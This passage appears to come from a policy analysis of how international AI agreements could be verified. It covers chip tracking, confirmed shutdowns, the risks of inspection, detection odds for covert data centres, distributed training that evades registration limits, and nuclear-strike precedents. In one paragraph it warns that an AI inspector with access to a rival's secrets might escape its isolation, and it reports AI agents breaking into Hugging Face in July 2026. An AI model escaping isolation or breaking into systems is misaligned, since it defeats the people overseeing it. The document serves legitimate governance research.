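Inspectors at a monitored site could restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart think one promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. Each group could still run a finished model for customers, because sending text takes little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to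 read any code.

Where inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors check continuously that they stay off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying that they are being used only as permitted. A large site draws a lot of power when running, so inspectors could monitor its electricity meters, backup generators and heat output. They could also put cameras on the racks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored site from a single point.

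However, a shutdown lasts only as long as the owner cooperates. An owner who expelled the inspectors could switch the chips back on and, at a large site, might finish a prohibited run within days. Inspectors could gain more time to respond by removing network equipment or storing it elsewhere. Even then, the owner has a reason to prefer a shutdown to an air strike, since it keeps the chips and can use them again if the dispute ends.

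Some proposals also include an off-switch that outsiders can operate. Baker and colleagues urge caution with monitoring tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. A hacker who gained control of a remote off-switch could stop every site that had one, without needing to know anything about the sites' pumps or transformers.

Much of this monitoring could start with people and cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

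How good the monitoring needs to be depends on its purpose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development while inspectors look for secret work. If inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, their chance of catching it within w months is

P = 1 − e^(−mw)

In his main example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up in secret. A 32 percent chance of detection in that time is enough to deter it, because it already benefits from the pause and would lose that benefit if caught. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. To cut this chance to 10 percent, a government would need a detection rate six times as high.

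The inspectors' task gets harder as the pause goes on because compute keeps growing even while research stops. After two years, the trailing country could catch up in less than six months, and the inspectors would have to work about twice as fast. The 32 percent depends on payoffs for which Gan says there is no evidence, but a shorter catch-up time would require faster detection under other payoffs too. In his model, the other country responds to proven cheating by restarting its own research, which does not require an attack.

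### Why openness is dangerous

Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the harm it does to security. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this harm has prevented many arms agreements. Their argument can be applied to AI as follows.

1. A state will restrain its own AI work only if it would probably catch a rival's cheating in time to respond.
2. Its satellites and spies cannot give it that assurance, because they rarely show what chips are computing.
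3. The rival therefore has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal information that would help an attacker.
5. The inspecting state cannot credibly promise never to use that information.
6. The rival will accept inspections only up to the point where the other side would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.
7. If inspections at that level would miss too much cheating, the two states cannot reach an agreement.

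Coe and Vaynman express the result as a range for τ, the chance that monitoring detects cheating:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The lower limit is the least transparency that deters cheating, and the upper limit is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would always be some level of monitoring that both sides accepted, however tempting it was to cheat.

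Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that treated every refused inspection of a data centre as proof of a violation could make the same mistake.

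Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. They never agreed on limits for military aircraft, partly because factories could switch from commercial planes to bombers. Inspectors could have told which a factory was building, but Britain feared they would also discover how few war supplies it had. Large data centres are as hard to hide as battleships, but, as with aircraft factories, their purpose is hard to judge from outside. Limiting their size or number might therefore need little inspection, but limiting what they compute would need a lot.

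How much inspections would reveal to rivals depends on what those rivals already know. An attacker with missiles mainly needs a site's location, which satellites can often provide for the largest AI data centres. Inspectors would learn finer details that are more useful to a saboteur than to a missile crew, such as which transformer has no spare and which pumps cool which hall. Inspecting a hidden site would reveal that it exists, which is the most valuable information for an attacker.

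Inspections are even riskier for a government when the inspected building also holds other secrets. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran opened its reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring, but not its military bases. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors might have gathered targeting information at those bases. A government could make AI inspections less risky by keeping its military work out of the data centres it declares. But it would then have a reason to leave its military AI sites undeclared, and those are probably the ones that worry its rivals most.

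### Could inspections show use without showing weaknesses?

The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, but then decided it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles later that decade, American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

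Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which an AI system inside the data centre would read the code and commands and report only whether the site was complying. People are less suited to the job because they can remember and pass on what they see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hypothetical monitoring devices in military data centres with no connection to the outside, which would release only short statements of compliance.

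Both sides would have to trust the device. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) asks whether a monitoring technology lets a state show that it controls what information it gives away. The owner must be able to confirm that the device sends out only the verdict, and the inspecting state must be able to confirm that the owner has not rigged it. Each would want to take the device apart, but would worry that the other might tamper with it while doing the same. Baker and colleagues think jointly vetted equipment could eventually solve this problem, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until research advances considerably. An AI inspector adds a further risk, because it would be a capable model with access to a rival's secrets, and it might escape its isolation, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

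For now, the simplest checks reveal the least, because nobody has to see the code to limit connections or confirm a shutdown. But even a perfect AI inspector would keep secret only what is on the computers. The inspecting state would still know that the monitored hall exists, roughly how many chips it holds and, in most schemes, where it is. Scher and Thiergart suggest that future chips could report only their general location, but inspectors would still need the address to check a shutdown in person.

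Governments willing to reveal much more could get stronger assurance now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs and code. The inspectors could use the companies' existing monitoring systems without waiting for new hardware, but they would also see most of what a competitor or saboteur would want to know. A government might accept this if it feared an AI disaster more than it feared its rival. However, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they treated AI security as a lower priority.

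### When an attacker can reach only the declared chips

Consider a programme with 950,000 monitored H100-equivalents and 50,000 hidden ones. A rival destroys 90 percent of the monitored chips but does not know where the others are. If h is the hidden share before the attack and f the fraction of monitored chips destroyed, the hidden share afterwards is

h′ = h / (h + (1 − f)(1 − h))

With h at 5 percent and f at 90 percent, h′ is about 34 percent.

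| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored chips | 950,000 | 95,000 |
| Hidden chips | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Hidden share of the total | 5 percent | 34 percent |
| Time for a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations | 58 days | 58 days |

Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the rival wanted. The attack removed more than 85 percent of the programme's compute. By the formula used earlier for strikes on data centres, this would delay a programme that was growing 2.5-fold a year and needed its full compute at once by about eight months. But if the rival wanted to stop a secret training run, the attack failed, because it destroyed 855,000 chips that inspectors could already check and did not slow the secret run.

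The attack may even have made a secret run easier. If the owner responds by expelling the inspectors, the 95,000 surviving chips are no longer monitored either. The programme then has 145,000 unmonitored chips, almost three times as many as before, and if it can use them together, it can complete the same run in 20 days.

A confirmed shutdown would have stopped all 950,000 monitored chips, more than the attack did, and left the inspectors in place to look for the rest. Like the attack, it would not have slowed the hidden run. Slowing that run requires finding the hidden chips, and inspectors with the right to ask questions and visit suspicious buildings are more likely to find them than outsiders who have just bombed the country.

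The assumed hidden share of 5 percent could be too high. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. They give this figure in a summary of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified agreement between the United States and China. If only 1 percent were hidden, the same attack would raise the hidden share to about 9 percent. Rodriguez and Cox also argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is reassuring only while the open projects are working, because in the 5 percent example the hidden chips equal about a nineteenth of the monitored chips before the attack and more than half of the remaining monitored chips afterwards.

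*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers the collapse of an agreement a bigger risk than a covert project. If an owner expels the inspectors and starts a prohibited run on its declared chips, the rival can locate the halls and interrupt the run by attacking them. The inspectors' last inventory would become less useful each week because the owner can truck chips away, but it would still help because building another hall with enough power to run them takes much longer.

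## Can a covert AI programme be found and interrupted?

A covert programme needs chips, a building with power and cooling, and people who know how to train models. Investigators can look for all of these, but chips leave the best records because so few companies make them.

### Following the chips

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the chips in this last group, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because a million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and the missing chips probably have many different owners.

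Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI had addresses for only 15 percent of the chips. Sales records are also unreliable when the buyer lies, and national estimates of smuggling, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, don't show where the chips are.

Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train one model together. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Epoch AI traced only 78 percent, and only as far as their owners. Plan A's figure is higher because it assumes an agreement, with access to chipmakers' customer records and inspectors on both sides. A government investigating an uncooperative rival would probably find a much smaller share.

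### Looking for the building

Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre recognisable. Ordinary satellite photographs show the equipment, and infrared images can show the heat.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. A data centre of that capacity fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers stands out beside a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

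| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus other heavy users of power |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus many ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

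The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Electricity records can help investigators find a covert data centre because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Investigators also need the local utility's cooperation, which a hostile government would refuse. Satellites can photograph a site without permission, so they can provide an independent check on building permits and company statements, as the Federation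 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. The best time to look depends on the kind of site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that building a large undersea data centre would be conspicuous, but the finished site would be much harder to detect, except perhaps during maintenance. A data centre in an ordinary industrial building attracts little attention during construction and may be easier to find once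 it is running.

### Finding the people

An intelligence agency can look for a covert AI programme by tracking specialists, even if the programme's buildings are disguised. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI. That is few enough for an agency to notice when a group of them leaves known employers and doesn't reappear elsewhere.

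Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A large staff is hard to keep quiet. If each employee had an independent 1 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of at least one leak within a year, and one with 50 people would have a 39 percent chance. The 1 percent figure is illustrative, and a police state might get it much lower. A project could also use AI systems in place of researchers, leaving fewer people who could talk. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

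He also thinks AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical presence.

### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy, published in July 2026, starts from the principle that inspectors must control every collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. They divide this into three tasks:

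- preventing violations at monitored sites
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

They then ask how each task changes as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Monitoring declared sites becomes more expensive but stays feasible, because inspectors check each chip individually. Tracking new chips also stays feasible as long as a few factories make them all. Finding undeclared chips gets harder, because smaller sites give off weaker signals and more innocent sites resemble them. Yet two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include no measures for finding hidden sites.

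If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 100 in a little over four, given the same training time. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips, but 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how fast the requirement is falling, so their argument establishes the order in which the tasks fail but not when.

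Successfully tracking new chips makes old ones much easier to find. If no new chip can reach a hidden site, the hidden stock can't grow, and investigators have to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Training across many small sites

A developer could also avoid having a large site by splitting training across smaller ones. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly over links far faster than a normal internet connection. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before sharing a compressed summary of the changes.

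*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who uses these methods to evade the strictest proposed limit, under which any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be registered. Each site stays within the limit and has only a consumer-grade internet connection, and the developer has up to two years. The last column of the table gives the size of the run at one efficient data centre that would produce an equally good model.

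| Target in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good run at one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Costs rise steeply because the copies of the model diverge during training and a small site lacks the memory for a model of the ideal size. For $3.8 billion, the developer could buy about 75,000 H100s and train a model that 10,000 H100s in one hall could train in about two months. The results for large runs are extrapolated from smaller experiments. Rahman made mostly pessimistic assumptions, so a real developer might do better.

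Splitting a training run across several sites hides the buildings but not the chip purchases. Investigators could trace 75,000 missing H100s through sales records, but the 32 needed for 10²⁴ operations would be lost among ordinary sales. Distributed training is therefore a much bigger problem for agreements with low compute ceilings. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and a registration rule that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Even with these measures, investigators who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

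### What could a hidden programme achieve?

The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute from a competent American search if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. The estimate is quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is as high as 1.5 million H100-equivalents because Plan A assumes a much larger world stock than today's. With today's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the same percentages would give 20,000 to 280,000. The forecasters say that their estimate is substantially uncertain and that many on their team had different intuitions.

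*Introducing Plan A* puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent and estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better ones) and gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on Plan A's rules, under which governments would let monitored sites add compute but hold back better training methods, so the covert project would have few chips and little to copy.

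However, a covert project can lag far behind the open ones and still break an agreement. If it hid 1.5 percent of today's compute, it would have about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Using them together at 40 percent of peak speed, it would complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest ceiling in the proposals, in about three months. A long lag is reassuring if the danger is that one country will overpower another, but much less so if any model above the ceiling would be dangerous in itself.

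Better algorithms could shorten the lag. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, one critic thought researchers would probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

Scher cites evidence that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount of computing that no known method could reliably detect. But Scher also cites reports from industry researchers that many ideas which succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A covert team could therefore look for new methods almost unnoticed, but would have to risk exposure to find out which of them work at scale.

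### Would outsiders find it in time?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that warnings should be reliable and arrive before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Estimates of how long investigators would take to find a hidden AI site rest mostly on assumptions.

Nuclear history is only a rough guide to whether a covert AI programme would be found. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts discoveries of covert nuclear programmes between 1991 and 2024 and finds a rate of 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years. The count leaves out programmes that nobody found, and it doesn't show how long the discovered ones had been running. The same paper cites International Atomic Energy Agency assessments that imply a detection probability of about 90 percent, but nuclear inspectors have more physical evidence to look for than AI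 inspectors would.

Suppose investigators need two years on average to find a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, and their chance of success is the same every month. The formula from Gan's model of a monitored pause then gives the following chances of finding the site before a run is complete.

| Size of run | Time needed | Search begins with the run | Search begins two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
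| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 0.4 percent | 63 percent |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 4 percent | 65 percent |
| 10²⁷ operations | 9–10 months | 33 percent | 75 percent |

Detection is most likely before the training run, while the owner is diverting chips, building the site and recruiting staff. A government that waits for signs of training will usually be too late. The last column is probably somewhat optimistic, because a site that has escaped notice for two years is likely to be better hidden than average.

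The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade would make detection much more likely to come first. At the same rate of detection, a project that needed ten years would have less than a 1 percent chance of staying hidden throughout. The chance of finding a hidden project in time thus depends less on the satellites than on whether the project needs weeks or years to do something dangerous.

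### Interrupting a programme that has no known address

Supply controls work even if the hidden project's location is unknown. If a government could stop all new chips from reaching the project, its share of world compute would fall from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent in a year and about 0.2 percent in two, with world compute growing 2.5-fold a year. Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments could, as a last resort, halt chip production because so few factories make the chips. But these controls would hurt every legitimate buyer, and the hidden project could keep using the chips it already had.

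A cyber operation needs access to the project's systems, which an intelligence agency might get through a supplier or an employee without knowing where the chips are. That access may be more useful for spying than for sabotage. An intruder who can read the project's files can learn what the chips are for, which satellite images can't show. Sabotage could reveal the intrusion and lose the agency its access. If the project is isolated from outside networks, the agency may need an insider, as the Stuxnet operation did, and that insider might also tell the agency where the site is.

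A physical attack requires knowing where the site is, but a large hidden site would be fragile once found. A covert project that depends on smuggled chips, or on chips it diverted before an agreement, may never replace its losses, whereas an open programme would keep receiving new chips.

If the project is spread over hundreds of small sites, an attacker has to find them one by one. Destroying a tenth of them would remove about a tenth of the compute, and Rahman notes that training with the newest methods can continue despite partial hardware failures. Many of the sites would probably be in commercial districts, where a strike could kill people with no connection to the project.

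### Attacking the wrong building

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose that one hidden AI site exists among N innocent ones, and that investigators apply k independent checks. Each check flags a hidden site with probability s and an innocent one with probability f. If a site fails every check, the chance that it is the hidden one is

P = sᵏ / (sᵏ + N × fᵏ)

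The table assumes that s is 90 percent and f is 5 percent. Its two columns correspond roughly to the number of data centres that investigators would have to search when looking for a 10-megawatt site and for a much smaller one.

| Checks failed | 1,000 innocent sites | 30,000 innocent sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 2 | 24 percent | 1 percent |
| 3 | 85 percent | 16 percent |

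Three checks might be enough to justify action against a large site, but a small site that they flagged would usually be the wrong one. They would also miss the hidden site 27 percent of the time. Real checks are less informative than this because they are not independent. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has both the steady power use and the heat of an AI data centre, so both checks would tend to flag it. Evidence of a different kind, such as a defector's account or purchase records, adds more than another image of the same building.

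The calculation also assumes that a hidden site exists. Iraq had no active weapons programmes in 2003, so every building that looked suspicious was a false alarm.

Technical evidence can mislead in the same way. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a digital check at a data centre may fail because of cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the checking software. Inspectors who treat every failure as a violation will accuse honest operators, but excusing every failure would make it easy for cheats to pass off violations as errors.

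The harm from a mistake depends on the response. A government can take a wrongly accused company off a sanctions list, but by then the company may have lost customers and suppliers. A cyber operation against the wrong target may disrupt a hospital or a bank. A mistaken air strike could kill civilians and start a war. It could also leave the real project running and show its owner that the attacker did not know where it was.

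Asking to inspect a suspicious building has far fewer drawbacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, and the state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested one.

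## What did nuclear programmes do after sanctions, sabotage and air strikes?

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to slow it down, so evidence of how the owner would respond has to come from attacks on other kinds of programme. Nuclear programmes have the longest record of such attacks. Governments have sanctioned, sabotaged and bombed them since the Second World War, and inspectors or former staff have sometimes revealed what the owner did next.

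| Case | What outsiders could see beforehand | Interruption | What the owner did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A declared reactor with foreign technicians and inspectors | Israel bombed the reactor | Built a larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Nothing declared | Israel bombed a reactor before it started up | Cleared the site; no replacement has come to light |
| Iran, 2021–2026 | Declared plants under shrinking inspection | Sabotage, then two rounds of air strikes | Enriched further after the sabotage; shut inspectors out after the strikes |
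| Libya, 2003 | A covert programme, partly known to intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then negotiation | Gave up the programme and let outsiders check |

### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq agreed to buy the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. It had asked for a reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France sold it a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports.

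Israel tried sabotage first. In April 1979 its agents used explosives to damage the reactor cores for Osirak at a factory near Toulouse, and they may also have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the larger of Osirak's two reactors in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

Saddam Hussein responded to Israel's 1981 air strike on the Osiraq reactor by expanding Iraq's nuclear programme. He brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005).

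Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was a ruin while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, hide the heat they gave off and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving a frame that was quick to rebuild. This concealment worked during the 1991 Gulf War, when, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others because it did not know they existed or where they were.

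### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view makes the best case for the raid, credits Israel with this. Without the reactor, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, and it had not solved the technical problems of enrichment when the war began.

How long this delayed Iraq depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. The table gives the main estimates and how long the reactor would have taken, under each, to make 5 kilograms, enough for one bomb of the most advanced compact design. Iraq would probably have needed more plutonium than that.

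| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Reiter thinks the highest figures are wrong and that foreigners at the site would have noticed any serious attempt to make plutonium. The CIA calculated that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but doubted that Iraq could build one without the IAEA or the French finding out. Making enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could withhold. On this view, monitoring had already largely prevented Iraq from using the reactor to make a bomb before Israel destroyed it.

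That argument assumes that France and the IAEA would have kept their access and acted on what they saw. Iran had bombed Osirak in September 1980, causing minor damage, and Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter also concedes that effective inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to start a secret programme anyway, but thinks the raid probably made it start sooner.

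Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further and argues that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Several people who knew the programme accuse Hamza of exaggeration. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the Duelfer Report, an American inquiry into Iraq's weapons, also linked the secret enrichment effort to the loss of Osirak, but added Iraq's failure to replace the reactor as a cause.

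By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Reiter thinks Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, because Iraq had not yet solved other problems, such as designing the explosives that compress the core. If he is right, Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is not evidence that the raid worked.

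The growth in staff and money is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 gave Saddam another reason to want a nuclear weapon. But Jafar's return within three months and the decision to hide the new work are hard to explain without the raid. The raid probably delayed the plutonium route, which was slow and closely monitored, and sped up a larger, unmonitored effort.

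### Syria's reactor

Syria had not told the IAEA about the reactor it was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but he refused, fearing a severe political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel bombed it alone in September 2007, and few governments objected. Fuhrmann reports that Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA and others from learning more. Inspectors who visited the following year still found traces of uranium.

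Syria is the best evidence that a single strike can work, since no replacement reactor has come to light. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why states might respond differently to attacks. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find another supplier. One that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and has officials and engineers with a stake in doing so. She expects mixed results for states in between. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

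Syria and Iraq each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked, so reliance on a single site does not explain why only Iraq built a bigger programme afterwards. Iraq had more trained staff and a leader prepared to spend billions. Syria was in a civil war within four years of the strike, and nobody knows whether its government would otherwise have tried again.

### Iran: sabotage and the move to 60 percent

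Iran already knew how to build and run centrifuges when saboteurs struck in 2021. On 11 April an explosion cut the power to the Natanz enrichment plant, which Stuxnet had attacked more than a decade earlier. Iran blamed Israel, and on 13 April it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, up from 20 percent. It began within the week.

Most of the work in enrichment is done in the early stages, when nearly all the material is the unwanted isotope. By the standard measure, uranium at 60 percent has already been through about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, the level used in bombs. The sabotage may have reduced Iran's output for some months, but Iran responded by enriching to 60 percent, which brought it closer to a weapon.

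The sabotage may have influenced when Iran took this step more than why. In April 2021 Iran was negotiating to revive the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States had left in 2018, so a higher enrichment level was also a bargaining tool. Iran's parliament had already ordered enrichment to 20 percent and less access for inspectors in December 2020, days after assassins killed a senior nuclear scientist.

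In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, destroying one of the IAEA's cameras there. Iran removed the others and refused for about six months to let the agency install new ones. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have hacked the cameras, but the IAEA rejected the idea. Whether or not the suspicion was sincere, it gave Iran a reason to make centrifuge parts unobserved. Iran allowed new cameras that December, then removed 27 of the agency's cameras from its nuclear sites in June 2022 after the IAEA's board criticised it.

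### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection duties, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. They hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

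An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. Visits by inspectors were a central part of the deal, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). But Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against this and can veto any action by the Council, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains.

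Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor on 12–15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this their only visit since the June 2025 strikes, while the Arms Control Association mentions periodic access to undamaged sites. Both say that inspectors have not seen the bombed sites. The IAEA therefore told its members in November that it could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

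Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 but has never let inspectors in. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while Western governments say that no technical obstacle remains. Iran also objects on security grounds. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account, complains that the United States has access to inspectors' findings and could use them to choose new targets. In November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which Iran cited as another reason to refuse, according to news.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*. These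 arguments serve Iran's interests but could still be valid, since its declared sites were under inspection when Israel and the United States bombed them.

### How much did the strikes delay Iran?

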